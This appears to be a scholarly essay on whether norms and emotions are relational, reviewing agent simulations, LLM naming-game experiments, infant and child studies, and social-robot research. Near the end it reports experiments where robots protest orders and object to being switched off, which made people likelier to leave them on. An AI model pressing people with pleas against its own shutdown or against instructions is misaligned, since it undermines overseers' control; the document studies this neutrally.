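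The result shows that an angry face can make a doubtful threat believable. It doesn't show whether anger is a state that binds a person or a signal with a conventional meaning, since the proposers could have reacted the same way on either theory. It also doesn't show that anyone thought the demand was justified. A proposer can give in to an angry person, as the neighbours gave in to the mafia boss, without thinking she has a right to the money.

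### Artificial agents that learn to punish

Simulations let researchers build agents that start with no norms and see how they come to behave. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to do whatever brings it more reward. The agents foraged for berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its effects came so late that an agent had trouble learning what had harmed it. In some groups, eating this berry was taboo, and other agents could punish an offender. The agents in these groups learned to avoid the poison more successfully.

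The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry, which made the agents do better overall. The agents had more offences to punish and so more practice at punishing, which made the useful taboo easier to learn. They learned to enforce before they learned to comply, because an agent could learn to avoid a forbidden berry only once others had learned to punish those who ate it.

This is good evidence that an arbitrary rule can be useful to a group that has to learn how to enforce rules, but not that interaction creates rules, because the researchers had decided which berries were taboo and rewarded agents for punishing the right offenders. In the terms used for Ruth and Daniel, interaction *taught* the agents a rule. The agents could be wrong about who had broken it only because the researchers had fixed the correct answer in advance.

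Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021) added emotions to a simulation called *Noe*. Before acting, their agents considered the emotional responses that keeping or breaking a norm would bring, and these responses affected how they enforced it. Agents that could do this complied more, and their society was better off. The emotions were variables in a program, so the simulation shows how such responses could stabilise a norm even if no one feels anything. But these agents, like those of Köster and colleagues, had a norm to respond to from the start.

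### A naming game among language models

In Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, the agents had an incentive to match each other but no rule to follow. They played a version of the *naming game*, a simple model of how a group could come to share a word. In the model's usual form, one agent picks a word from its own list and says it to another. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. Each agent sees only its own conversations, but the group ends up with a single word.

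Ashery and colleagues replaced these mechanical agents with *large language models*, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a request. Each group consisted of copies of one model, usually 24. At each step, the computer picked two at random and gave each a freshly shuffled list of ten letters. Each chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt recorded its last five meetings, with both players' choices, the result and the agent's own score.

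The agents were asked which letter "Player 1" should pick in a 100-round game between two players, and the prompt did not mention a group. They had an incentive to match their current partner, but none to bring about agreement across the group.

All the groups converged on a single letter. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reached a shared convention by the fifteenth round of play across the population, while groups of the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also converged, at about the same speed, and so did groups that chose from 26 names. A few names were about equally popular at first, and then one quickly became dominant.

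The agents' behaviour meets only some of Lewis's conditions for a convention. They conformed, and there were equally good alternatives. But Lewis also requires everyone to expect everyone else to conform, and this to be common knowledge, whereas these agents had no information that anyone existed besides Player 2. Binmore and Richard Moore reject the requirement of common knowledge. Tyler Burge argues that an isolated people's language would be conventional even if they believed it was the only possible one. Ashery and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any unwritten and arbitrary pattern of behaviour that a group shares, and their groups clearly had one.

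The payoffs made it a coordination game and the prompt described a partnership, but Ashery and colleagues found that agents often treated the other player as an opponent, and sometimes accepted a loss to reduce the other's score. Ross and Dumouchel would call this a failure of game determination, because some agents played a contest instead of the game that the researchers had set.

### A preference that shows up in the group

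Some letters won much more often than others, even though the letters were interchangeable, and the favourites varied between models. One explanation is that individual agents already preferred those letters. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, for instance, most picked A at the start, and the group always settled on A. But groups also had favourites when individual agents had shown no significant preference on their first move. Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*.

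A simpler game with only two letters, Q and M, showed how a group came to favour one of them. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. On the second move, they usually kept a letter that had just succeeded (99.4%) and switched after a failure (97.3%), and the overall split was still about even. By the third move, 56.3% of choices were for M. The difference came largely from agents with mixed records. An agent that had played M and met Q, and had then played Q and met M, went back to M 85% of the time. With the letters exchanged, an agent went back to Q only 45% of the time. Agents then met M more often, so M succeeded more often, and the group settled on it.

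Ashery and colleagues say that the bias is hard to deduce from agents in isolation. This is true if we test only an agent's first move, but the percentages above describe how a *single* agent responds to a given record. Someone who had measured its responses to every possible record, and knew who met whom, could work out how often the group would settle on M without observing any group. The result is a good reason to test language models in groups as well as alone, but it does not show that the group has a preference beyond its members' dispositions. The earlier example of two agents, each friendly if the other had just been friendly, led to the same conclusion.

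### Minorities that overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group held to its convention. They started each group in full agreement on one of two letters and added *committed* agents, which always played the other letter. The rest of the group switched to the other letter if there were enough committed agents, and otherwise mostly kept to the old one.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a group's chosen letter was 2% in one case with Llama 3, or a single agent in a group of 48, and 67% in another with Llama 2. The letter that groups tended to choose anyway was harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 groups that started in agreement on the less favoured letter abandoned it even without committed agents. Theoretical models had suggested thresholds of 10% to 40%, and an experiment in which people played a similar game supported a threshold of 25%.

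Human norms can also change quickly, but not always for the same reason. In the mid-1980s, North American executives went within about two years from boozy business lunches to strict disapproval of drinking during working hours. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on game theory infers that many of them had long disliked the lunches but had kept quiet because they thought that others approved. The language models had no such hidden preference. They started to choose the new letter as they met it more often and it filled their five-meeting records.

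### Convergence without correction

The executives changed both what they did at lunch and what they criticised in others. Such criticism, and people's acceptance of it, distinguishes a rule from a habit, as Hart illustrates with chess players.

In the naming game, no agent could correct its partner, protest or accept a correction. When two agents chose different letters, both lost 50 points, even if one had followed the group's convention and the other had broken it. In the early stages, each would then usually switch to the other's letter, whereas a person who corrects someone expects the other person to change.

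Retaliation isn't the same as correction. Suppose four firms have agreed to keep prices high by limiting their supply, and each follows *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating at first and then doing whatever the other side did last. If demand falls and prices drop, the firms may conclude that one of them has cheated, start to undercut one another and never stop. Tit-for-tat gives them no way to offer or accept an explanation.

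Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, thinks that a norm must both describe an equilibrium and work as a rule, giving people expectations about which behaviour will bring approval and which will bring sanctions such as gossip or ostracism. Leibo and colleagues develop a similar idea in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). On their theory, people mostly act by asking, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this one, and they answer by completing a familiar pattern, much as a language model completes a text. Standards of appropriateness differ between settings, so a joke that suits a bar may not suit a funeral. On this account, conduct is normative because the group conventionally encourages or discourages it.

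This theory avoids circularity better than Brandom's, because it can describe sanctions as behaviour that makes other behaviour more or less likely. It also implies that a group of artificial agents would have norms if they had converged on what to punish. But it counts too much as a norm. If a village always jeers at people who stammer, it has a conventional pattern of discouraging stammering, but someone who stammers has not done anything incorrect. Leibo and colleagues could reply that the villagers *treat* stammering as inappropriate, and that a scientific theory need only explain how they come to do so. That is a reasonable aim, but it leaves open whether the villagers' treatment is ever justified.

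In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a *public goods game*, in which everyone benefits from contributions to a common fund but each player does better by keeping their own money. Agents could join a group whose members could pay to reward or penalise one another, or a group without this option. Some models sustained a high level of cooperation. Others wavered, cooperated less over time, or stuck to a fixed strategy whatever happened. Surprisingly, models built to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, had particular difficulty cooperating.

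A fine in this game is closer to correction than the lost points in the naming game, because the punisher gives something up to impose it and chooses which agent to fine. But an agent could impose a fine simply to change another's incentives, as a shopkeeper raises a price to discourage bulk buying. To find out whether the agents were holding one another to account, researchers would need to let them argue. They could then check whether an agent withdrew a fine after learning that a technical fault had caused a missing contribution, whether bystanders objected to an undeserved fine, and whether an agent accepted the kind of fine it had imposed on others. These tests would provide evidence about how the agents use a standard, but not about whether they care about it.

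### What human text may already have supplied

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about coordination, including studies of the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that Ashery and colleagues' results could therefore come from memorised training data. On their view, the models recognise the game and reproduce the outcome described in that text, so nobody can tell from the results whether a convention emerged.

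Ashery and colleagues had already tried to guard against this. They reworded the prompt in two ways, and replaced the letters with random six-character strings, chosen so that the agents had no initial preference between them. The groups still converged and showed a collective bias. The bias also appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), they accept that contamination from training data is an important problem for this kind of research, but maintain that it does not explain their main findings.

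The two sides are partly talking about different things, because training could have supplied either the particular convention or the habit of coordinating. It is unlikely to have supplied the convention when the names were random strings, since no human community has ever agreed on one of them. In that respect, the groups did produce something new. But the habit of repeating what worked and switching after a failure may well come from human text, and given that habit and these payoffs, convergence is not surprising. People who play the naming game in a laboratory also arrive with a lifetime of practice at coordinating, and we still say that they made a new convention.

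The objection is more serious for norms than for conventions, because human writing is full of complaints, apologies, excuses and accusations of unfairness. If language models started to protest when one of them used the wrong letter, they would be acting more as if they had a norm, but they would also be more likely to be drawing on how people write about norms. Such a group could still make a *particular* norm through its exchanges, as two new colleagues do, but it could not show how agents with no grasp of norms came to have their first one.

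Agents that learn from scratch, like the berry foragers, avoid this problem because they have not been trained on text. A stronger experiment would give them no taboo and no reward for punishing, and leave them to discover both. If they came to punish some arbitrary conduct, the researchers would know that the pattern had arisen among the agents. The researchers would still have to decide whether an agent that avoided punishment had accepted a correction or had only learned which actions are punished.

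## Experiments with infants, children and adults

Two-month-old babies come closer than language models to meeting other agents without any norms, because language models are trained on text about apologies and fairness. Psychologists have tested what babies this young expect from a partner, how early children treat other people's conduct as wrong, and how far adults' perceptions and smiles depend on someone else.

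### A mother with a still face

In 1978, the American psychologist Edward Tronick and his colleagues introduced the *still-face procedure*. A mother plays with her baby as usual, then looks towards the baby with a neutral expression and doesn't speak, touch or respond. After a minute or more, she resumes playing. During the still face, babies typically try several times to get a response, then look sombre, turn away and withdraw.

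Tronick and his colleagues thought that face-to-face play has rules and goals that both partners share, and that the mother was breaking these rules. In their view, she offered to play by turning towards her baby, and refused by keeping her face blank. If babies grasp such rules, there are norms between them and other people long before they can talk.

But a baby may simply have come to expect a response. *Pre-linguistic infants employ complex communicative loops to engage mothers in social exchanges* reports that babies vocalised for longer while their mothers were unresponsive, and interprets this as an attempt to keep the interaction going. A baby could make that attempt without thinking its mother had wronged it, just as a man can shake a torch that has gone out without thinking the torch has wronged him.

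The basic result is robust. Mesman, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg combined many studies in 2009 and found that, on average, babies smiled less, looked at their mothers less and showed more distress during the still face, and had not fully recovered when play resumed. Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe (2022), in *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, report that the reaction is reliable from the age of two months. Individual babies vary, though. Using a smartphone version of the procedure, *The association of maternal-infant interactive behavior, dyadic frontal alpha asymmetry* found the expected fall in positive emotion in 68% of babies and rise in negative emotion in only 53%.

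Most of this research comes from North America and Western Europe, where middle-class parents spend a lot of time face to face with their babies. Vreden, Ndyareeba and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Variation in Emotional Reactivity and Regulation in Infants*, tested 138 ten-month-olds in a British city, a Ugandan city and a group of Ugandan villages. In all three places, babies smiled less and looked at their mothers less during the still face. The babies in the two cities also became more distressed, but those in the villages, where carers often carry babies on their backs, showed no significant increase. However, about half of the Ugandan babies sat on a mat because they didn't tolerate the stroller, compared with 10% of the British ones. Where babies sat affected their distress, and the researchers adjusted for this statistically.

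Vreden and colleagues also describe a study by Broesch and colleagues in rural Bolivia, where babies showed no still-face effect even when their mothers kept holding them while ignoring them. The babies did touch themselves more, which may have been their way of coping.

*Universality without uniformity* (Wefers, Schuhmacher and colleagues, 2022) tested whether babies mainly miss the kind of exchange they are used to. The babies were 3 and 4.5 months old and lived in Münster, Germany, or in Kichwa communities in rural Ecuador. In one test, an unfamiliar woman interacted with the baby face to face, without touching, and then stopped. In the other, she held and touched the baby and then broke off contact. Babies from both places reacted to both interruptions, but the Kichwa babies, who spend more of the day in bodily contact, reacted more strongly than the German babies when the touching stopped.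 This suggests that all babies are prepared for some kinds of exchange, and that experience affects which interruptions trouble them most.

### Live and recorded mothers

A blank face may be unpleasant in itself, and many mothers can't keep one during still-face experiments. Some look sad or scared, and their babies tend to be more agitated. To test whether babies care about responsiveness, researchers need to remove it while keeping the mother's usual smiles and voice.

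In a 1985 study by Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen, mothers and their babies, aged 6 to 12 weeks, saw and heard each other over closed-circuit television. After a period of live contact, the researchers showed each baby a recording of what the mother had just done. She smiled and talked as before, but she was no longer responding to the baby. The babies became upset.

Critics suggested that the babies had simply grown fussier over time, and in 1998 Rochat, Neisser and Marian found no clear sensitivity to replay in two-month-olds. Nadel, Carchon and colleagues (1999), in *Expectancies for social contingency in 2-month-olds*, answered the criticism by adding a second live period after the replay, with no visible break between the stages. The ten babies smiled less, looked less and frowned more during the replay. When the mother was live again, seven of them became more positive and less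 negative, and the group attended to her significantly more. Babies who were only getting tired would not have recovered. However, the sample was small, and Terrace and colleagues say that babies react to replay by four months, and earlier only in some studies.

The replay result is better evidence for a relational account than the still-face result, because the same smiles pleased a baby when her mother was responding to her but not when they were replayed. Her pleasure therefore depended on more than her mother's expression. But an inner-state theorist can say that the baby had come to expect her mother to respond, and that the recording disappointed this expectation. The replay also removes only the mother's responsiveness, since the baby can still react to the woman on the screen. Terrace and colleagues describe second-by-second recordings of mothers with four-month-olds in which the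 responsiveness was reciprocal, though mothers adjusted to babies more than babies did to mothers.

Live responses also help babies learn standards that already exist. In one experiment that Terrace and colleagues review, mothers answered their nine-month-olds' babbling with either vowel sounds or words. The babies started to babble in the same patterns, but not if a recording of the mother's responses played at moments unrelated to their sounds. In another experiment, nine-month-olds from English-speaking families kept the ability to tell Mandarin sounds apart after twelve sessions with live speakers, but babies who only saw or heard recordings of the same speakers did not. In both cases the language existed before the baby, so the interaction did not create the standard.

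### Finding a partner by touch

Adults can explain what they notice, but they also bring a lifetime of experience of other people. In an experiment published in 2009, Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart reduced the contact between two adults to almost nothing. *A Sensorimotor Signature of the Transition to Conscious Social Perception* traces the idea to Murray and Trevarthen's television method.

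*Joint Perception of a Shared Object* describes an experiment in which two people, say Ruth and Daniel, sit apart and each use a mouse to move a point along an invisible line. Ruth feels the same pulse on her hand whenever her point meets Daniel's point, an object that stays still, or a *lure* that copies Daniel's movements at a fixed distance. Each has to click whenever they think they are in contact with the other.

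The lure moves just as a person does, because a person is moving it. But when Ruth's point meets Daniel's, both feel a pulse, whereas when it meets his lure, only she does. The averages in the original experiment were roughly as follows.

| What a participant touched | Did the partner feel it? | Share of contacts | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | Yes | 52% | 66% | 1.3 |
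| The partner's lure | No | 15% | 23% | 1.5 |
| The fixed object | No | 33% | 11% | 0.3 |

Two-thirds of the clicks were correct, so the pairs did well. But the last column shows that participants were no less likely to click when in contact with the lure than when in contact with the partner, so individuals apparently couldn't tell the two apart. They clicked more often on the partner because they met the partner more often.

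This happened because people who feel a pulse tend to turn back to find its source. If Ruth crosses Daniel's point, both feel it and turn back, so they keep crossing each other. If she crosses his lure, he feels nothing and carries on, taking the lure with him. When she turns back, she finds empty space. Ruth can return to the fixed object as often as she likes, but its pulses depend only on her own movements, so she can learn to recognise it.

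Enactivists think this strongly supports their view that people can make sense of things together in ways that neither could alone. The pair distinguishes person from lure, although neither member can. An opponent can reply that the success follows from two individual habits of turning back and the layout of the line, much as the corridor dance follows from two habits of sidestepping. Both descriptions are correct. The habits explain the success, but only when two people have them and each can affect the other, and someone would never find the distinction by studying Ruth's reactions to single pulses. This supports a relational account of an achievement, but gives less support to a relational account of norms, because a click on the lure is a mistake only by the standard in the experimenters' instructions.

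In a later version, Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami told pairs that they were a team, and asked each person to click once per trial and rate how clearly they had felt the other's presence. People tended to identify their partner correctly and report the clearest awareness in trials where the two regulated the contact together. The title of their 2014 article, *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, makes a stronger claim than this correlation supports, since a good exchange could cause a clear experience in each person without constituting it. *The Feeling Is Mutual* reports that people's awareness of a partner was clearer when the two had recognised each other, but not when only one had recognised the other. This is hard to explain if recognition is just one person detecting another. But trials in which both succeed may also involve longer or steadier contact,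 which could account for the clearer experience.

*Using minimal human-computer interfaces for studying the interactive development of social awareness* proposes that such experiments can serve as small, fast models of how social awareness develops in childhood, since adults have to learn to perceive someone through an unfamiliar device. It answers the objection that this confuses development with learning by saying that the line between them isn't sharp. A greater difficulty is that the adults already know there is another person to find, while a baby would have to discover that too.

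### Smiles and their audience

Damiano and Dumouchel's claim that expression comes before emotion suggests that a smile should depend more on company than on private feeling. In 1979, Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston studied when people smile in public places. At a bowling alley, they observed bowlers after 1,793 balls. Bowlers often smiled while looking at or talking to their friends, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. In a second study, bowlers rarely smiled while facing the pins but often did after turning to their friends. Pedestrians smiled far more when they were talking to someone, and only slightly more in good weather than in bad. Ice hockey fans fit the claim less well, since they smiled both when they were with others and when something went well for their team.

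Fernández-Dols and Ruiz-Belda found something similar among gold medallists at the 1992 Olympic Games. The winners were presumably happy throughout the medal ceremony, but they smiled much more while interacting with officials and the public than while waiting.

Observers in a bowling alley can't hold people's feelings constant, so in 1991 Alan Fridlund tried to separate the effects of feeling and company on smiling in an experiment. He showed participants a pleasant film and measured the activity of the muscle that raises the corners of the mouth. Participants watched with a friend, alone, alone while believing that their friend was doing an unrelated task nearby, or alone while believing that their friend was watching the same film in another room. They smiled more in more social situations, even though they didn't report feeling happier.

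This is good evidence against the idea that a smile simply displays how happy someone is, but it fits Damiano and Dumouchel's theory less well than it first seems to. The friend in the other room could not see the smile or respond to it, so there was no exchange between them. The participant's belief about the friend made the difference, and a belief is an inner state. And if reported happiness stayed the same while the company changed, participants had feelings that did not depend on the company. Damiano and Dumouchel could reply that "emotion" does not mean these feelings, but they would still have to accept that people have them.

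People's feelings also affect their smiles more in some settings than in Fridlund's experiment. Hess, Banse and Kappas (1995) varied how funny a film was and who watched it with the participant, and found that both affected people's smiles.

### Children who correct a puppet

These experiments do not test norms directly, because the babies shown a blank face and the bowlers facing the pins did not have to judge whether anyone had acted wrongly. Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested such judgments in 2008 with children aged two and three. An adult taught each child a simple new game. After they had played for a while, a puppet asked to join in and did something that was a mistake in the game. With other children, the puppet did the same thing in a context where it was not a mistake.

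Children of both ages protested, criticised the puppet or tried to teach it more often when it had made a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so in more explicit words. The puppet made the same movements in both conditions, so the children were treating the action as wrong *in this game*, not just reacting to something odd. They did this although the puppet had done them no harm. Hart's chess players also criticise wrong moves, but the experiment did not test whether the children would accept such criticism themselves.

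These children had learned the rules from an adult, but in a 2011 study Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello left out all talk of rules and of the right way to do things. Three-year-olds still treated an adult's new action as the correct one if she performed it as though it were familiar to her rather than improvised. Whether she acted like a teacher made no difference. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Schmidt, Butler and colleagues had three-year-olds watch an adult do something once, with no sign that there was any rule about it. Some of the children then objected when someone else did it differently.

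In that last experiment there was no rule, so the children who objected were mistaken. Relational and inner-state theorists can agree on this, since nobody had communicated a wish for the action to be obligatory, and only the child had the relevant attitude. Like Dietrich and Spiekermann's dreamers, the children had only the illusion of a norm.

Three-year-olds don't extend every rule to everybody, however. In another study from 2016, Schmidt, Rakoczy and colleagues gave 96 of them the chance to agree on an arbitrary rule with puppets. The children later enforced it only against puppets that had joined the agreement, not those that had dissented or knew nothing about it. If any puppet had dissented, the children acted as though there was no rule for anyone, even when nine out of ten had been in favour. So young children seem to treat some norms as the way things are done and others as binding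 only on those who made them. Adults would not usually require unanimity, but the second kind of norm resembles the promises and held doors that Carassa and Colombetti describe.

Children can also make rules without help from adults. Göckeritz, Schmidt and Tomasello gave groups of three five-year-olds a task in which the same problems kept recurring, and didn't tell them how to solve it. The groups developed their own ways of doing the task and presented them to newcomers as the way it has to be done. But five-year-olds already know what a rule is, so the experiment shows how children add new norms, not how they acquire their first.

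To test whether these findings extend beyond children in European cities, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2022) studied 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, some of them small-scale. Each child learned a sorting game and then watched another child who had apparently learned different rules. In every society, children intervened more often when the other child seemed to be sorting incorrectly, but how often and how they intervened varied. The more the observers intervened, the more likely their partners were to adopt their way of sorting. Unlike a puppet, these partners could respond to the correction in their own way.

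### A readiness to see norms, or a history of correction

On the inner-state reading, children are already inclined to see norms when they come to deal with others. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues describe a natural tendency to go from "is" to "ought". The single-action experiment is the best evidence for this, because the child and the adult had not communicated about the action before the child objected. The similar results in eight societies also suggest that the tendency is part of human nature.

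The relational reading appeals to the child's earlier experience of being corrected. By the age of three, a child has heard "no", "not like that" and "say sorry" thousands of times. She may have learned that there is usually a right way to do things, and then applied that lesson to an adult who seemed competent. People correct children in every society, so this reading, too, predicts similar results across societies.

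Racine and Carpendale (2008), in *Navigating norms as responsive and responsible agents*, give a general defence of a relational reading, without discussing the puppets. They are replying to Bransen, who used the example of a messy office to suggest that we wouldn't hold a child responsible for making the mess. They ask how he knows that the child is not yet answerable. They agree with him that normativity is a relational property and not an individual one, but reject his inference that scientists cannot study it because an outside observer would see only causes. On their view, people become responsible agents by being treated as such, by giving and being asked for reasons, and psychologists can investigate how this happens.

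Racine and Carpendale distinguish behaviour that merely *accords* with a rule from behaviour that *follows* it. Adults first train a child to act in accordance with rules that the adults themselves are free to follow or break. Later the child follows the rules too. Racine and Carpendale adopt the philosopher Wolfgang Huemer's view that there is no moment when she first does this, just as there is no day on which a child first hoped for something. If so, it would be a mistake to look for an experiment that shows when a child first follows a norm. A two-year-old who hands the puppet the right piece and a three-year-old who explains the rule may be at different points in the same gradual change.

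This makes the relational reading more plausible but also harder to test, since any early sign of normative understanding could result from still earlier exchanges. Nobody can ethically raise a child without correction to see whether she would protest. Racine and Carpendale mention less direct evidence from bonobos that Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues raised in close contact with people. The researchers treated the apes as entitled to ask for and receive reasons, and the apes developed abilities that many had thought uniquely human. If apes with this upbringing began to hold others to rules and apes without it did not, that would be evidence that exchange matters. But families also correct their dogs every day, and the dogs do not hold others to the rules, so some inner readiness is clearly necessary. Both readings are compatible with that. They differ on whether it is already a readiness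 to see *norms*, or something more basic, such as an interest in other people's approval, which becomes normative only through exchange.

### Dependence and constitution

Experiments can resolve part of this dispute. Nadel and colleagues changed one factor while keeping the rest the same, and showed that babies' pleasure depends on live responses. Researchers could follow children over several years to find out whether those who receive more correction start to protest earlier, and whether children accept criticism before they offer it.

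We still could not learn from such findings what a norm consists in. Suppose children never protested until other people had corrected them hundreds of times. An inner-state theorist could say that correction had caused the attitudes that norms consist of, and a relational theorist could say that it had brought the children into the practice in which norms exist. Both would predict the same protests at the same ages.

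To separate these views, an experimenter would have to keep everyone's inner states fixed and change only what happened between them. The study of agreements with puppets comes closest, because the same action counted as a breach for a puppet that had agreed but not for one that hadn't. But the agreement also changed what the child believed about each puppet. Even without that difference, the experiment would measure whether children *think* the puppet has broken a rule. The children who objected after seeing a single action also thought a rule had been broken, even though no rule existed.

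## Experiments with robots that simulate emotion

People chose every word and movement of the puppets that three-year-olds corrected. Engineers who build social robots also decide what, if anything, goes on inside the robot. On most views, these robots can smile, sulk and plead without feeling anything. If a person and such a robot could still answer and correct each other, norms would not require feelings on both sides.

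People respond to a robot's expressions, but they also respond to films, so these responses are not enough to show that a norm exists between person and robot. Evidence of a norm would have to include people holding the robot to account, for instance by blaming it or asking it for reasons, and accepting that it may do the same to them.

### Three ways to build an emotional robot

Damiano and Dumouchel classify emotional robots by what their builders are trying to produce. The *internal* approach gives a robot a model of a human or animal emotional system, which generates its expressions, while the *external* approach gives it only the expressions. They compare this contrast to the philosopher John Searle's distinction between strong AI, which aims to create a mind, and weak AI, which aims to simulate one. Deep models of emotion are extremely hard to build, and purely expressive robots are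 not very believable.

A third approach, the *affective loop*, focuses on the interaction between robot and user. The robot detects the user's emotional expression and responds with one of its own, and the user responds in turn and gradually becomes more involved. Some of these robots also have mechanisms for generating emotions, but engineers usually invent these mechanisms or base them only loosely on those of animals.

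Suppose Ruth's firm puts a robot at its reception desk. On the internal approach, a rude visitor would raise a variable modelled on animal stress, and a high value would tighten the robot's voice. On the external approach, the robot would frown at any loud voice. On the affective-loop approach, it would also detect whether the visitor calmed down after the frown, and would soften or keep its expression accordingly.

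Damiano and Dumouchel think the affective loop treats emotion as relational, although roboticists have not put it that way. They contrast it with a trend that the psychologist Raya Jones called a "relational turn", in which researchers judge how social a robot is by asking its users. In their view, this moves sociability from the robot to the user's perception, whereas a relational property would belong to the robot and user together. Their point also applies to much of the research on whether people see robots as moral agents, since that research too consists of asking people.

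### Likeness of behaviour and likeness of organisation

Scientists sometimes build a version of a thing to understand it. Biologists make synthetic cells to test theories about how the first cells formed. Damiano and Dumouchel assess such models by two criteria. A model is *phenomenologically relevant* if it behaves like its target, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. It is *organisationally relevant* if it reproduces the way the target works, according to some scientific theory. An electric candle is only phenomenologically relevant, because it flickers like a flame but burns nothing. A synthetic cell could be only organisationally relevant if it worked like a natural cell but did something no natural cell does.

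Damiano and Dumouchel's verdict on social robots depends on what the robots are supposed to be models of.

| Target | Behaviour to reproduce | Organisation to reproduce | Verdict on the robots of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One individual's emotion | The signs of emotion that a person or animal displays | The internal mechanisms that produce the emotion | Some likeness of behaviour, little or none of organisation |
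| Affective coordination | An exchange of expressions | The process in which each party's expressions help to determine what the other is disposed to do | Partial likeness of both |

The robots are the same in both rows, but the verdicts can differ because a model can be good for one purpose and bad for another. A street map, for example, can show junctions accurately without showing hills. The criteria don't settle which target is the right one for a theory of emotion, so someone who thinks anger is a state of one person can accept the second verdict but deny that it is about anger.

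The second verdict also holds for fewer robots than it first seems to, because interaction changes the dispositions of only some robots. If the receptionist frowns at every loud voice for ten years, it influences visitors without being influenced by them, so half of the process that Damiano and Dumouchel call affective coordination is missing. Neither row includes correction, so a robot could match a human partner on both criteria without anything in the exchange counting as a mistake.

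### Robots that object

In a 2014 experiment, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz had people give orders to a small humanoid robot. One order was to knock down a tower of cans that the robot had just built. For some participants, the robot protested and acted more and more distressed if they insisted. These participants were more likely than the others to leave the tower standing.

People might have given way because the robot looked human. Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) compared a small humanoid robot with one that did not look human in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*. Their initial results showed no significant difference in how people behaved or in how much agency they attributed to the robot. People might also have been responding to the robot's voice, regardless of what it said. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz investigated this in *When Robots Object* and reported evidence that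 a protest in words is useful even if the robot doesn't speak it aloud.

If the words matter more than the voice or the body, people may have treated the protest as a reason and not just a distressing noise. But they could also have stopped because they felt sorry for the robot, or because they didn't want to seem cruel in front of a researcher. If they thought they owed the robot a justification, we would expect those who went ahead to offer one, for example by telling it that the experimenter needed the cans.

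Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) asked the same kind of question in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* Each of their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week's schedule and playing a question-and-answer game with a robot. With some participants the robot was sociable and talked about its own experiences, while with others it kept to the task. Participants could then choose to switch the robot off, and in half of the conditions it objected.

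People were more likely to leave the robot on if it objected to being switched off. Horstmann and colleagues had also predicted that people would hesitate longest when a sociable robot objected, but they hesitated longest when a robot that had kept to the task suddenly did so. The researchers suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot. If so, the hesitation is poor evidence that people respected the robot's wishes, because surprise alone could explain most of it.

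Horstmann and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people mistreated robots when told to, sometimes despite feeling compassion for them. Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues used a robot as the learner in a repeat of one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter orders participants to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. Participants felt uncomfortable and showed compassion, but all of them went up to the maximum voltage, compared with 40% in the corresponding experiment with a human learner. In another study, everyone told to smash a small robot with a hammer did so, and most of them giggled or laughed.

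The contrast with the human learner suggests that a robot's pleas have less authority than a person's. Participants' obedience alone would not show this, since the 40% who gave a human the maximum shock presumably knew that he had a right to complain.

### Putting a robot in a closet

In 2012, Peter Kahn and his colleagues reported an experiment with 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. An experimenter then interrupted Robovie's turn in a game and put it in a closet, although it objected. In interviews afterwards, most children said that Robovie had feelings and could be a friend. They thought it deserved fair treatment, but they didn't think it was entitled to its freedom, since people could buy and sell it. The 15-year-olds attributed less to Robovie than the younger children did.

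These children made a judgment about fairness, which is more than a reaction to an upset voice, but the judgment was about how people should treat Robovie. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes *moral patients*, which can be the targets of right and wrong actions, from *moral agents*, which can do right and wrong. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. If the children thought that the experimenter had wronged Robovie, they were holding the experimenter to account.

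In the same year, Kahn and his colleagues also tested whether people hold a robot morally accountable for harm it causes. The robot, Robovie, misjudged how well each of 40 students had done in a game, which prevented them from winning 20 dollars. In interviews, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a person but more than they would a vending machine.

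Of the classic experiments, this one comes closest to people holding a robot to account, since the students had a real grievance. However, the experiment measured what they told an interviewer afterwards. As with the fines in the public goods game, it would be more revealing to test whether an excuse makes a difference. For instance, the students might blame Robovie less if it explained that somebody had covered its camera. To treat it as they treat people, they would also need to accept its criticism when they themselves had miscounted.

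In an experiment by Margaret Traeger and her colleagues (2020), the robot was the one admitting fault. Fifty-one groups, each with three people and a robot, played 30 rounds of a cooperative game. After each round, depending on the group, the robot made a vulnerable remark (such as admitting a mistake), made a neutral remark or said nothing. People in the groups with the vulnerable robot talked considerably more to one another, shared the conversation somewhat more equally and thought better of their group.

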